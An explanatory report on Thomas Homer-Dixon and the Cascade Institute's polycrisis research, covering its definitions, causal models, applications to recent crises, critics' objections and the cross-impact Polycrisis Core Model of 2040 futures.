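# Thomas Homer-Dixon and the Cascade Institute on systemic and catastrophic risk

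## Homer-Dixon, the institute he founded and its partners

Thomas Homer-Dixon (born 1956) is a Canadian political scientist who studies threats to global security. In 2020 he founded the Cascade Institute, a research centre at Royal Roads University in Victoria, British Columbia. Its researchers study how crises in the economy, the climate, politics, health and technology cause and worsen one another, which they call a global polycrisis. They also look for remedies, from deep geothermal power to ways of strengthening democracy. "Polycrisis" became a buzzword at the 2023 World Economic Forum in Davos. The Cascade Institute has tried, with institutes in Potsdam, Stockholm and Cambridge, to define the term and build a body of research on it.

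### From environmental scarcity to synchronous failure

Homer-Dixon grew up outside Victoria, the son of a forester, and worked on oil rigs before he studied political science. He finished a doctorate on the causes of conflict at MIT in 1989 and then asked how environmental damage might lead to war. In the Canada School of Public Service's *Reflections by Thomas Homer-Dixon* (2026), a video interview, he recalls that he expected scarcity to lead to violence indirectly, while most people expected communities to fight over the scarce resource itself, such as a well or a patch of farmland. In his account, scarcity makes people poorer, pushes them to migrate, and weakens the state by shrinking tax revenue. It also strengthens whoever already holds the land or water, and they can then make the state serve their own interests. These social effects combine with other causes to produce violence.

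He published the argument in the journal *International Security* in 1991, led a team that looked for the pattern in poor countries, and twice briefed the US vice president, Al Gore. The institute's methods go back to this work. Homer-Dixon had started by drawing causal diagrams, the first of which he calls "a mass of spaghetti", and decided that the usual tools of political science were inadequate for causes so numerous and indirect. He turned to complexity science, the study of systems whose overall behaviour nobody could predict by examining their parts.

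In *The Ingenuity Gap* (2000), Homer-Dixon asked why some societies cope with scarcity and others do not. The management theorist Julian Simon had argued that scarcity stimulates invention, so resources have no real limit. Homer-Dixon agreed that people are inventive but thought the supply of useful ideas can run short. By ingenuity he means recipes for arranging people, resources and technologies to solve a problem, and the gap opens when a society needs complicated recipes faster than it can produce them. He thinks people are far better at making laptops than at collective action on the climate. He also doubts that AI will correct this, because developers train it on a stock of knowledge with the same imbalance. That is a reason to expect AI's help to be uneven, but not necessarily small. The Cascade Institute's *Institute Origins* gives a similar diagnosis. It says that officials and activists,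 each busy inside one field, fall back on small fixes, and that the institute exists to supply the analysis they lack.

*The Upside of Down* (2006) added the idea of catagenesis, or renewal through breakdown, in which a crisis can make it possible to change arrangements that nobody could change before. Its main case was the Roman Empire. The book also introduced "synchronous failure", which *Synchronous Failure* (2015), by Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, developed into a sequence. First, several stresses interact inside one system until its behaviour shifts. Similar shifts happen at the same time in other, largely separate systems and combine into a bigger crisis, which then spreads across system boundaries to the whole world. The paper's cases were the financial-energy and food-energy crises of 2008 and 2009.

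This outlines most of the later polycrisis theory, and its co-authors included some of the institute's future partners. Among them were Johan Rockström, who went on to direct the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the ecologist Carl Folke, who in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A new landscape of global crises* (2015) urged more research on how energy, food, water, climate and finance connect.

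Homer-Dixon wrote *Commanding Hope* (2020) partly for his two young children, after what he says were two and a half decades spent on diagnosis. He concedes in the book that much of what passes for hope is wishful thinking and feeds denial. But he argues that people who lose hope stop acting, so they need hope that takes account of the evidence and still gives them something to aim for. The institute's Polycrisis Core Model, which maps possible world futures in 2040, has a best outcome named the "Hope Attractor", and Homer-Dixon cites it as a major reason he has become more optimistic. Because he thinks hope is necessary, he has a stake in finding grounds for it, so the model's optimistic results deserve at least as much checking as its pessimistic ones.

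### High-leverage interventions

Homer-Dixon left the University of Waterloo for Royal Roads University on January 1, 2020. The McConnell Foundation, a Canadian charity, had put $300,000 towards the planned centre. In an account he wrote for Royal Roads during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, he gave two scientific premises for the institute.

One premise of the Cascade Institute's work is that the world's social and natural systems are complex in the technical sense, so a small change can have a large effect and a large change almost none. This makes the present dangerous, because the whole system may be close to an irreversible turn for the worse, but a well-chosen intervention could also do far more good than its size suggests.

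The other premise is that societies depend on bundles of worldviews, institutions and technologies that hold one another in place. In his example, the private car supports a belief in personal freedom, that belief supports free markets, and both support the car. A government that wants fewer cars therefore has to address how people feel about freedom.

A "high-leverage" intervention is a modest action within such a bundle that sets off a much larger change. In one possible route that Homer-Dixon sketched, a shift in beliefs about the climate, like the one behind the school strikes, would bring masses of people into politics. Investors would then see fossil-fuel assets as riskier, and money would move faster into clean energy. The institute calls a helpful chain reaction like this a virtuous cascade. The institute's name refers both to such cascades and to Cascadia, the Pacific coast region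 where it is located.

Its historical examples of virtuous cascades are the fall of the Soviet-bloc governments and the rapid shifts in public attitudes to smoking and gay marriage. These show that such cascades happen, but they are weaker evidence that anyone can tell beforehand where to intervene, because the disproportion between cause and effect that gives some actions leverage also makes those actions hard to identify. Homer-Dixon seems to accept this. He told the Canada School of Public Service that people who intervene in complex systems have to be experimental and prudent, and in Royal Roads University's *The “Hail Mary” Institute* he compared his centre's work to a last desperate pass in football.

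### Programmes, staff and money

The institute began with six researchers and two programmes prompted by the pandemic. One team mapped how COVID-19 might destabilise the economy, energy and food supplies in turn, and the other looked for opportunities for rapid change in social norms.

The present structure takes some piecing together. The Cascade Institute's *Media Kit*, still online in August 2026, names four areas of research in its introduction and then describes five programmes:

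- polycrisis
- deep geothermal energy
- "scale up and acceleration", which looks for ways to speed up the move to clean energy
- anti-polarization
- the revitalizing and defending of democracy

In September 2026, the menu on the Cascade Institute's *Scientific papers* page no longer had an entry for anti-polarization but had a new one for permafrost carbon. The polarization work has most likely moved into the democracy programme, since the media kit lists Shandell Houlden as the anti-polarization fellow, while the institute's *Team* page lists her under democracy and scale-up. That leaves four programmes with fellows, plus the permafrost project, for which the team page lists only one affiliated researcher.

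The institute is small for the size of its subject. In May 2026 its team page listed 18 staff, two resident fellows who hold research chairs at Royal Roads, and ten affiliated researchers. Five of the staff are polycrisis fellows, two of whom also work on scale-up. The slides for Homer-Dixon's *Pathways to the Hope Attractor* (2026) show a polycrisis team of nine, including Homer-Dixon and the institute's graphic designer.

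The institute is a registered charity affiliated with the university. By spring 2023 it had raised $12 million from private donors, institutions and several levels of government, towards a ten-year target of $40 million. Its *Funding* page lists 21 supporters, including the Canada First Research Excellence Fund, the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan and the V. Kann Rasmussen Foundation, but gives no amounts.

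Some of the larger sums on record went to geothermal energy, which Homer-Dixon offers as a model of high leverage. The idea is to drill more than five kilometres into hot, hard rock and use the heat to generate steady, carbon-free electricity. The technology first needs heavy investment in testing, but could then spread widely. According to Royal Roads University's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), the programme received over $3 million in early 2024 from the Grantham Foundation, the Rethink Charity Foundation and a climate fund run by Founders Pledge. Two years later the federal government announced $468,000 for a first national roadmap for deep geothermal energy, according to Natural Resources Canada's *Canada invests in its first national geothermal energy roadmap* (2026). An industry coalition leads that project and the Cascade Institute serves as its secretariat, so the sum is not simply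 income for the institute.

### What makes several crises a polycrisis

The French thinkers Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word "polycrisis" in the 1990s. Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, applied it to Europe's overlapping troubles of the mid-2010s, including Brexit, the Greek debt crisis and the arrival of refugees from Syria. The historian Adam Tooze took it up in the early 2020s.

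The Cascade Institute, quoting a 2024 paper on how crises become entangled, says on its *Polycrisis* page that a global polycrisis exists when crises in several global systems are "causally entangled in ways that cause major human harm". A global system here means a densely connected, planet-wide system that human life depends on, such as the food supply or the climate.

The word "causally" distinguishes a polycrisis from crises that merely coincide. In a polycrisis, the crises feed one another, so waiting for them to pass is a poor plan. Tackling them one at a time is too, since the others can revive a crisis that a government has calmed. If a pandemic, a war and a wave of authoritarian politics merely coincided, each would run its course, and people could wait for normal life to return.

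Homer-Dixon described the entanglement of risks to the Canada School of Public Service as his institute's hypothesis. The Cascade Institute's *About the Polycrisis Program*, an older page, states as fact that entangled risks now do far more harm than they would separately. That claim is hard to test because nobody can observe how much damage the same crises would have done if they had not been connected.

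The threshold for a polycrisis has also fallen. In 2022 the institute and its Potsdam partners described a polycrisis as a possible future event, "a single, macro-crisis" of runaway failures that would irreversibly degrade humanity's prospects. The current definition requires only major harm, which makes it much easier to say that a polycrisis is already under way. It also distinguishes a polycrisis, which could become catastrophic but doesn't have to, from catastrophic risk, a term some researchers reserve for events that kill at least a tenth of humanity.

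*Understanding polycrisis* (2025), a review of how people use the term, reports some critics' objection that analysts may see links between things that are only weakly related. It also reports a counter-proposal, "polysolutions", the idea that the response to one crisis helps with others, since trouble often prompts invention and cooperation. Homer-Dixon could accept much of this, because catagenesis and virtuous cascades rest on a similar idea. How often crises bring such benefits remains in dispute, and a definition cannot settle it.

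### The partners and the call for a research programme

Four outside institutes appear as partners of the polycrisis programme, and they contribute quite different things. The two in Potsdam have shared the work on theory. Five people from three institutes wrote *A call for an international research program* (Homer-Dixon, Renn and colleagues, 2022). Homer-Dixon and his research director, Scott Janzwood, were from Cascade, and Rockström and Jonathan Donges were from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. Ortwin Renn was scientific director of the Institute for Advanced Sustainability Studies, since renamed the Research Institute for Sustainability. All five also co-wrote the 2024 paper on entanglement, whose lead author was Michael Lawrence of Cascade.

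The call starts from the observation that scientists understand many single risks in depth but know little about the causal links between them. It raises the questions of what might be speeding up and synchronising the risks, and what people could do to slow or reverse the process. It proposes a worldwide consortium of research groups, which the Research Institute for Sustainability described as a good match for the Futures Lab that the UN secretary-general had suggested. In a *New York Times* essay, Homer-Dixon and Rockström added that the consortium should report regularly to governments and the public, with the explicit aim of prompting them to act.

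The link with the Stockholm Resilience Centre is the oldest, dating from the 2015 paper, but the centre is not listed among the institutions behind the call or the field's later Roadmap. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to human survival, takes part mainly through individuals. One of its researchers, Luke Kemp, is also a Cascade affiliate and helped write a 2024 paper on the global risks of Donald Trump's re-election. Another, Constantin Arnscheidt, co-wrote the Roadmap. The Roadmap's page lists the Cambridge centre as a collaborator, while the centre's own notice credits Arnscheidt by name.

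### Polycrisis.org and the Roadmap

The institute launched the website Polycrisis.org in September 2023 (Planetary Security Initiative, 2023). In *A hub for the growing polycrisis community*, Shipman and Janzwood trace the site to a 2022 workshop held by the V. Kann Rasmussen Foundation and say the institute consulted the workshop's participants on the design. The site offers a guided introduction that includes a section on critics, a library of texts, and a map of people and organisations in the field.

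An entry qualifies if it discusses the concept in substance, offers a framework for crises that cross several systems, or covers crises in at least three of 15 listed systems, which include climate, food, education and worldviews. The institute's first diagram, in 2020, had eight systems, and its model of 2040 has 11. Different purposes may justify different lists, but a theory of crises that cross system boundaries needs a way to tell where one global system stops and the next begins, and nobody has settled that yet.

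Lawrence, Shipman and seven colleagues based their *Polycrisis Research and Action Roadmap* (2024) on a broad consultation of people already active in the field, including a two-day workshop on the field's main obstacles and opportunities that the Cascade Institute led in Potsdam in May. The Roadmap is therefore a fairly frank self-assessment by people who think the subject worth pursuing. In their summary, *Roadmap Identifies Gaps, Opportunities, and Priorities for Polycrisis Research and Action* (Research Institute for Sustainability, 2024), Lawrence and colleagues concede that "polycrisis" has no agreed definition. Researchers still differ over whether the world has one polycrisis or many, how much weight to give to power and human choice, and how strongly crises must interact before the word applies. Lawrence and colleagues suspect that some of these disputes have no resolution and ask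 theorists at least to state which side they take.

Their practical complaints are that the field has a "negativity problem" that puts audiences off, and that it largely leaves policymakers out of the research. They recommend hiring communications experts and finding officials willing to champion the work. They also want more participants from the Global South, paid research posts, annual meetings and some means of coordination. These last requests suggest that the consortium of 2022 had not yet taken shape two years later.

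They ask colleagues doing empirical research to name the systems and crises under study, define their boundaries explicitly, and compare past polycrises with the present one. Their other main priority is to identify the mechanisms by which a crisis in one system spreads to another.

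## How crises become entangled, and the theory applied to real emergencies

The institute and its Potsdam partners published a first answer to the Roadmap's question about how crises spread between systems a few months before the Roadmap came out. In *Global polycrisis*, Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) explain how a crisis starts in a single system and how it can then reach others. The paper is conceptual, with diagrams and examples but no dataset or simulation, and they offer its pathways as a source of hypotheses.

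### The stress-trigger-crisis model

A complex system like the world economy is always changing, but its behaviour mostly stays within a familiar range because some of its processes counteract disturbances. When shares become overvalued, for example, investors sell and the price falls. Lawrence and colleagues call this condition an equilibrium and picture it as a valley, with the system's current state as a ball inside it. Events keep knocking the ball up the sides, but it rolls back down.

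Stresses are slow processes, such as climate heating or rising inequality, that make the valley shallower by wearing down a system's ability to steady itself over years or decades. A trigger event is quick, usually local and mostly unpredictable, like a big bankruptcy or an uprising. The ball would roll back after such a knock in a deep valley, but it can roll out of a shallow one. The system is in crisis while the ball is between valleys, provided the instability also harms many people.

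The crisis ends when the ball settles. If it settles into the same shallow valley, another crisis is likely. It can also settle into a worse state, such as lasting poverty and repression. Lawrence and colleagues would not call that a crisis, however terrible it was, because the harm would come from the system's stability. They give slavery as an example of such harm.

Their worked example is the financial crisis of 2008–9. The stresses were a growing trade in opaque securities built on overvalued housing, and cross-ownership among big financial institutions. The trigger event was the collapse of Lehman Brothers. Central banks ended the crisis by rescuing banks, slashing interest rates and pumping money into economies. The world economy then settled into a new equilibrium of low growth and very low interest rates, which lasted until COVID-19.

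The institute's diagrams put a multiplication sign between the stresses and the trigger event. In the Canada School of Public Service's *Governing in a Complex World Series* (2024), a recorded lecture, Homer-Dixon explained that the sign works like a logical "and", so a crisis requires both. That seems too strict, because a hard enough knock would push the ball out of even a deep valley, and a large asteroid would presumably wreck even a healthy food system. The claim holds up better as a matter of degree. The more stress a system is under, the smaller the event that can tip it.

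Measurement is a more serious difficulty. *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis* (Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon, 2024), a guide for governments, firms and communities, defines a shock as a disturbance too weak to push a stressed system into crisis, and a trigger event as one that does. So nobody can be sure whether a disturbance is a shock or a trigger event until afterwards. The guide also lists workable indicators of equilibrium and disequilibrium as something analysts still have to develop. For now, people can use the model to organise an explanation or identify systems that look fragile, but not to tell how close any of them is to tipping.

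### From one system to another

Lawrence and colleagues adapted three broad pathways from ecology, where a 2018 study had compared thirty kinds of abrupt ecosystem change and looked for causal links between them. Several systems can share a stress, a crisis in one system can set off a domino effect in others, or effects can act on their own causes in a feedback loop. The 2024 paper expands these pathways to six elementary links, which researchers can combine.

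| Link | Example |
|---|---|
| One stress weakens several systems | An ageing population burdens healthcare and shrinks the workforce |
| One trigger event sets off several crises | Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the sanctions that followed, hit both energy and food |
| Stresses in two systems worsen each other | Poor families spend their money on food instead of education, stay poor and so stay hungry |
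| A stress in one system produces a trigger event in another | Climate heating disrupts habitats, animals and people meet more often, and a virus crosses over |
| A crisis in one system adds a stress or trigger event to another | COVID-19 deepened inequality, and government spending in response set off inflation |
| Two crises alter each other | A security crisis diverts resources from climate action, while climate damage fuels conflict over resources |

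The guide reduces the six to four by merging shared stresses with interacting ones and dropping the shared trigger event. That omission is odd, because the invasion of Ukraine is a clear example of a shared trigger.

Feedback loops matter most to the theory because Lawrence and colleagues think they make crises happen together. They compare the process to metronomes on a sliding platform. Each metronome nudges the platform as it swings, the platform nudges the others, and soon they all tick in time. That explains how crises could synchronise, but the paper's evidence that they are doing so consists mainly of examples and of figures on how connected the world has become. Air freight grew sixfold between 1980 and 2020, and merchandise trade grew twelvefold between 1980 and 2022, although the trade figure is not adjusted for inflation. The parts of global systems have also become more alike,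 which adds to the danger, just as planting a single crop exposes a whole field to one disease.

Lawrence and colleagues' main example of a loop starts with economic turmoil, which creates grievances that populist leaders can use to win power. These leaders promote nationalism and cut economic ties with other countries. This worsens the turmoil, but the leaders can blame foreigners for it and gain more support. Wider loops include weaker international cooperation, climate change, migration and violence. Many of these loops include nationalism, and the researchers infer that people's ideological reactions will do much to shape the future. They may be right, but the number of loops that include nationalism is weak evidence of its importance because the researchers chose what to include in their diagram.

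### COVID-19 through the model

Lawrence and colleagues trace the pandemic to a stress, more frequent contact between people and animals. The trigger event was the transfer of a virus to humans, which one of their diagrams places in a wet market. The virus's origin is still disputed, but a laboratory leak would fit the model just as well. Rapid global transport, another stress, let the virus spread worldwide.

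The pandemic then acted as a trigger event for healthcare systems that already suffered from chronic underfunding and staff burnout. Hospitals could no longer provide their normal services, which did harm well beyond that of the virus itself, and their weakness made the pandemic worse. The pandemic also disrupted supply chains, and this disruption combined with existing stresses to produce global inflation. The war in Ukraine and commodity shortages worsened by extreme weather added to the inflation. The diagram continues into the future with bank failures, a global financial crisis, failed harvests, famine and finally civil violence, outcomes the paper calls "somewhat speculative".

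The next step is to count arrows. The pandemic is influential because many arrows lead from it to other elements of the diagram, and inflation is vulnerable because many arrows point to it. As the guide explains, the count alone is not enough to choose a remedy. Removing any one cause would have prevented inflation if the causes had to act together, but would have changed nothing if each could have produced inflation by itself. Economists have argued for years over how much of the inflation came from supply disruptions and how much from government spending, and a diagram without numbers cannot do much to settle the question.

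### Trigger fixation

Trigger events are easy to see, so people tend to blame them. Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon call this "trigger fixation", and their example is Canada's 2023 wildfire season, the worst on record. Several leaders blamed lightning and unattended campfires, though neither was new. Climate change, changes in land use and poor forest management had added fuel and made the weather more favourable to fire. Leaders who blame only the trigger avoid responsibility for those causes and make it likely that the fires will return.

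This advice is persuasive for wildfires, because sparks are too common to prevent them all. It is weaker where trigger events arise in a few known places. The 2024 paper itself recommends restricting wet markets, bushmeat and the illegal wildlife trade, which would prevent pandemics partly by preventing the trigger event. If stresses and trigger events are both necessary, as Homer-Dixon holds, a government can prevent a crisis by removing either, and it should consider which is easier to remove.

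### The war in Ukraine

The institute applied these ideas to an ongoing emergency well before it published the paper. According to the Cascade Institute's *The global systemic consequences of the Ukraine-Russia War*, it convened eight experts on March 24, 2022, a month after the invasion, to look for effects that others had not anticipated. Their fields included food, finance, security and climate policy. The panel met again on May 5 and also discussed a diagram by Homer-Dixon of how a polycrisis might develop.

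Lawrence's *Mapping the global systemic consequences of the Ukraine-Russia war* maps the panel's conclusions as four feedback loops. Two described effects that had already begun. The war raised food and energy prices, which worsened social tensions and contributed to violence, as in Sri Lanka and Haiti. The same price rises combined with broken supply chains and the after-effects of the pandemic to produce stagflation, a mix of inflation and low growth. The panel expected hardship to strengthen nationalist movements over the longer term, which would undermine international cooperation. Over decades, weaker cooperation would let climate change worsen, and droughts, floods and displacement would bring more conflict.

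The short-term loops weakened sooner than the map suggested. The UN's index of world food prices peaked in March 2022, the month of the panel's first meeting, and then fell for a year. In July 2022 the UN and Turkey brokered a deal that let grain ships leave Ukrainian ports, and it held for a year. Inflation came down in most rich countries during 2023 without a global recession. These outcomes don't refute the map, because it gave no probabilities or dates for its short-term loops, but that omission is a weakness in a tool meant to improve foresight. The map also had no place for a response like the grain deal. It is too early to judge the slower loops, and nationalism's later successes are only weak evidence for the map because nationalism has many other causes.

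### Trump's re-election

*Impact 2024* (Homer-Dixon, Kemp and colleagues, 2024), first published a month before the US presidential election, compared the likely effects of a second Trump administration with those of a Harris administration. It combined published commentary with confidential interviews, and looked for critical junctures, chains of knock-on effects and feedback loops that crossed system boundaries.

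They thought Trump much more likely to start a trade war with China that slowed global growth, to embolden authoritarians at home and abroad, and to weaken multilateral institutions. Mass deportations would cause labour shortages and a downturn. The worst case was war between great powers, though they called the worst "far from inevitable" and said much depended on how other countries and organisations responded.

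In *Can we prevent Trump 2.0 from spiralling into catastrophe?*, written after the election, Shipman and Lawrence described some of the eight vicious cycles the research had identified. In one, deportations damage farming and construction, the economic pain feeds hostility to immigrants, and the hostility justifies more deportations. In another, an American withdrawal makes an international body less useful to its remaining members, so more of them leave. They advised Canada to stay in such bodies and urge its allies to do the same.

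The choice to study Trump invited a charge of partisanship. The Cascade Institute replied in its *IMPACT 2024* FAQ that Trump had promised to disrupt the systems it studies, while Harris had mostly promised to stabilise them, and that it would examine an equally disruptive Democrat in the same way. That is a fair reason for studying Trump, but researchers who dislike a politician may still find harmful loops more readily than others. Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledged that their values influenced the analysis and said they had tried to make their assumptions visible.

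Many of the immediate predictions came true. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered withdrawals from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. In spring 2025 the United States and China raised tariffs on each other to over 100 percent. But Trump had campaigned on tariffs and withdrawals, so these were not hard to foresee. A better test is whether the predicted loops took hold, and on that the record is mixed. Argentina soon announced that it too would leave the World Health Organization, but one more departure is weak evidence of a wider exodus. The United States and China cut their tariffs sharply in May 2025 instead of escalating further. According to a Brookings summary of his views, an analyst named Rosen argues that China concluded the tariffs would not meaningfully limit its export-led growth.

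### The Iran war and the harvests of 2026

In spring 2026, Homer-Dixon and Collins warned in *Cascade researchers warn of “bad-to-worse” crises in The New Republic* that the war on Iran was about to combine with bad weather. The op-ed draws on no panel or map, but its reasoning follows the model closely. Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz to most trade, and about a third of the world's seaborne fertilizer passes through it. The closure also cut off Gulf supplies of natural gas and sulphur, which fertilizer plants need. Plants in South Asia shut down, China restricted its exports, and American farmers planted the least spring wheat since 1970.

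Homer-Dixon and Collins cited an 80 percent chance that El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that shifts rainfall around the world, would develop that year, and a 25 percent chance of an extreme one. Crops short of fertilizer would then also face drought or flood. Many governments already had record debts from the pandemic, and food price spikes had led to riots in 2007–08 and 2010–11. In the op-ed, Homer-Dixon and Collins called for contingency plans that covered fertilizer and weather together, international coordination of fertilizer supplies, and food aid before the harvests failed.

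The forecast is hard to score because it gives odds for the weather but none for hunger or unrest, stating only that the consequences "will be severe". Yerkes and Martin Rodriguez (2026) wrote in July, in *How the Iran War Worsens the Climate Crisis*, that people were only beginning to tally the war's true cost and that fears of renewed fighting were rising. Ellison (2026) also made the forecast's central connection in April, in *El Niño Will Supercharge Shocks Like the Iran War*. Homer-Dixon and Collins add an explanation of why governments might miss the connection: defence ministries watch the strait, agriculture departments watch fertilizer and treasuries watch debt, but nobody is responsible for working out how these problems interact.

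### A framework for assessing systemic risk

Ajay Gambhir led a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*, co-written by Homer-Dixon and Shipman, that offers a more general procedure for that job. The team developed it by examining two recent global crises, one in food and one in energy. Analysts who follow it study how a system is built, including what purposes it serves and who holds power in it. They consider ways to transform the system as well as protect it, use several methods, and report their uncertainties.

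In practice, this adds to the institute's diagrams by including politics in the assessment from the start and making analysts less dependent on a single map. It cannot supply the missing evidence about how strong each causal link is.

### The objections

The most common complaint about "polycrisis" is that it is vague. Rakowski, Schaan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Global Polycrisis*, scanned 2,299 publications and analysed the 59 that examined the subject in enough depth. They found a shared core idea very close to the institute's definition, but they had excluded publications that used the word only as a buzzword, so the agreement is among people who take the concept seriously. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, adopt the institute's definition because it is more specific than the general idea. Homer-Dixon is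 not fond of the word and told the Canada School of Public Service that it makes him think of parrots.

The institute has largely answered the complaint as far as wording goes, though Lawrence and colleagues admit that they left the threshold of harm "somewhat ambiguous" for later researchers to refine. Scholars also disagree with them about when a crisis begins. On their definition, the Cuban Missile Crisis was not truly a crisis, because the catastrophe never happened. Other scholars say a crisis begins when the risk is high and leaders must decide, which is when a warning is most useful. Lawrence and colleagues reply that politicians can less easily abuse a definition based on actual harm. Both definitions are useful, but theirs is a less natural fit for an institute that wants to warn people in time.

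Some critics think the concept of polycrisis is unnecessary because the world has seen intersecting crises before. Lawrence and colleagues agree that crises intersected during the oil shocks of the 1970s and again in 2008–9, but argue that today's connections and environmental damage are on a new scale. Others say that talk of polycrisis hides the capitalist interests behind the world's troubles. That criticism applies poorly to this paper, which blames neoliberal economic policy for making the world economy more fragile.

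A more damaging objection is that people see links between weakly related events. The institute replies that a polycrisis requires a causal mechanism, and that not every crisis has a significant connection to every other. It criticises the World Economic Forum's risk maps because they record which risks survey respondents believe go together. Only four of the Forum's top ten risks for 2023 were still in the top ten a year later, which suggests to the institute that respondents pick whatever is in the news. But the institute's own guide also allows analysts to draw on surveys, expert opinion and "intuitions", and its Ukraine map rested on the judgment of eight people. The 2024 paper says that today's crises are "certainly interconnected, although exactly how remains unclear". Some links are well documented, such as the one from the war to food prices, but the certainty is premature for the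 long chains that end in famine or world war.

Another argument, known as "polysolutions", is that the response to one crisis can help with others. Lawrence and colleagues grant that one crisis can dampen another but say the real danger lies in crises that reinforce each other. That may be true, but their method makes it hard to check. The basic diagrams in the guide show only how one thing promotes another, so anyone who follows the guide will find vicious cycles but not the effects that could dampen them.

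The Iran war already offers some examples of dampening effects. Phenomenal World, which publishes a newsletter on the polycrisis, reports that the war is speeding up the move away from fossil fuels, and the World Resources Institute notes that a recent boom in solar power has helped protect Pakistan from rising fuel costs. The critics have shown that analysts should look for such responses, but not that the responses are large or quick enough to cancel the harm, since neither of these replaces lost fertilizer. The guide says that more advanced diagrams can include dampening loops, and the institute would have a better answer to its critics if it made them standard.

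## The Polycrisis Core Model and its three futures for 2040

The Cascade Institute built its Polycrisis Core Model to find out how 11 global systems could settle together by 2040. The institute's causal diagrams have no numbers and mostly leave out influences that dampen a crisis, but the model includes both. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2.5 and gives its full results.

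Older world models, such as the one behind *The Limits to Growth* in 1972, consist of differential equations and need measured quantities, so they represent physical processes much better than politics. Homer-Dixon (2026) argues in *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* that experts on societies mostly have fuzzier knowledge, such as medium confidence that one development would lead to another. The German scholar Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed cross-impact balance analysis in 2001 to combine such judgments. The method requires little more than addition, so people without mathematical training can follow it.

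### How the model works

The team calls these systems descriptors. Five are social (the economy, type of polity, world order, inequality and conflict), and the other six are energy, climate, health, food, transportation and information technology. Each descriptor has three to five possible states, for a total of 45. The states for health, for example, are a high, medium or low global burden of disease, and those for polity range from strong democracy to "nonocracy", the absence of a central state. A scenario combines one state from each descriptor, so there are 4,050,000 possible scenarios.

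The team then judged how each state would affect every state of the other ten descriptors in 2040. A score of 3 means high confidence that one state would promote the other, and −3 means high confidence that it would inhibit the other. Widespread nonocracy, for instance, scores 3 for its effect on international fragmentation. The scores for one state's effects on all the states of another descriptor must sum to zero, so the team had to offset this 3 with negative scores for nonocracy's effects on other world orders.

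The grid has 1,832 cells, and the institute counts each as an empirically grounded judgment. This count is generous because it includes the zeros and because, in each of the 450 groups, the team's other scores determine the last one.

To test a scenario, analysts take one descriptor at a time and add up the scores that the scenario's other ten states give to each of its possible states. The descriptor fits if the state with the highest total is the one already in the scenario. A scenario is consistent if all 11 descriptors fit. In symbols, let $C_{ij}(k,l)$ be the score that state $k$ of descriptor $i$ gives to state $l$ of descriptor $j$, and let $z_i$ be descriptor $i$'s state in the scenario. The scenario is consistent if, for every descriptor $j$ and every alternative state $l$,

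$$\sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}(z_i, z_j) \ge \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}(z_i, l)$$

so a state that ties for first place still fits.

Here is an invented example with only two descriptors. Each row gives the effects of one state on the states of the other descriptor.

| | Democracy | Autocracy | Managed technology | Unmanaged technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | | | +2 | −2 |
| Autocracy | | | −1 | +1 |
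| Managed technology | +1 | −1 | | |
| Unmanaged technology | −1 | +1 | | |

Democracy with managed technology is consistent, because each favours the other. So is autocracy with unmanaged technology. The other two pairs are inconsistent.

Analysts adjust inconsistent scenarios step by step, a procedure called succession, and the outcome depends on the rule they use. For example, a scenario with democracy and unmanaged technology is inconsistent because democracy favours managed technology and unmanaged technology favours autocracy. The "global" rule changes both descriptors at once, which gives autocracy with managed technology. Neither descriptor fits there either, so both change back, and the scenario cycles forever. The "local" rule changes only the worst-fitting descriptor. Technology is off by 4 points and the polity by 2, so technology changes, which gives a consistent scenario of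 democracy with managed technology.

A consistent scenario's weight is the number of scenarios that end up there, including itself. In the example, democracy with managed technology has a weight of 1 under the global rule and at least 2 under the local rule, even though the scores are the same. Weimer-Jehle (2009) writes in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* that the rules he describes always give the same consistent scenarios but may give them different weights.

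### Eleven stable worlds

Of the 4,050,000 scenarios in version 2.5, 11 were consistent. Each is an attractor, meaning that other scenarios move towards it during succession, for which the team used the global rule.

| Scenario | Weight | Total impact score | Information technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmented world, civil or proxy war, 2.5–4°C of warming | 1,009,056 | 58 | Unmanaged |
| Rival blocs, civil or proxy war, over 4°C | 904,447 | 62 | Unmanaged |
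| Rival blocs, civil or proxy war, 2.5–4°C | 585,637 | 61 | Unmanaged |
| "Mad Max" | 539,844 | 116 | Limited |
| Fragmented world, civil or proxy war, over 4°C | 189,685 | 62 | Unmanaged |
| Strong autocracies in rival blocs, international war | 102,994 | 60 | Managed |
| Fragmented world, non-state violence, peak oil | 85,395 | 62 | Limited |
| Illiberal democracies in rival blocs, international war | 68,604 | 53 | Managed |
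| Fragmented world, civil or proxy war, peak oil | 48,260 | 61 | Limited |
| Fragmented world, international war, peak oil | 45,213 | 63 | Limited |
| "Hope" | 11,118 | 81 | Managed |

Homer-Dixon and colleagues group nine of these as "Illiberal Decline". All nine have low growth, high inequality and some form of war or widespread violence, and about 3.04 million scenarios, or 75 percent, end in one of them. In "Mad Max", states, economies and industrial food production have failed. "Hope" has strong democracies, little violence, low inequality and breakthroughs in clean energy and farming, though the world is still heading for 2.5 to 4 degrees of warming by 2100. About a quarter of one percent of scenarios end in "Hope".

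The weights add up to only 3.59 million. The other 460,000 scenarios presumably end in cycles like the one in the example. If so, about 40 times as many scenarios end in cycles as reach Hope.

An outcome's weight counts the hypothetical starting points that lead to it, all equally, however far-fetched they are. It is therefore not the probability of that outcome, although Homer-Dixon (2025) encourages that reading in *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5* by calling the stable outcomes probable. In the latest results, the real world's one starting point leads to what Homer-Dixon calls the Deterioration Attractor, unless people intervene. The steps of succession do not correspond to years, so this result does not show that the world would get there by 2040.

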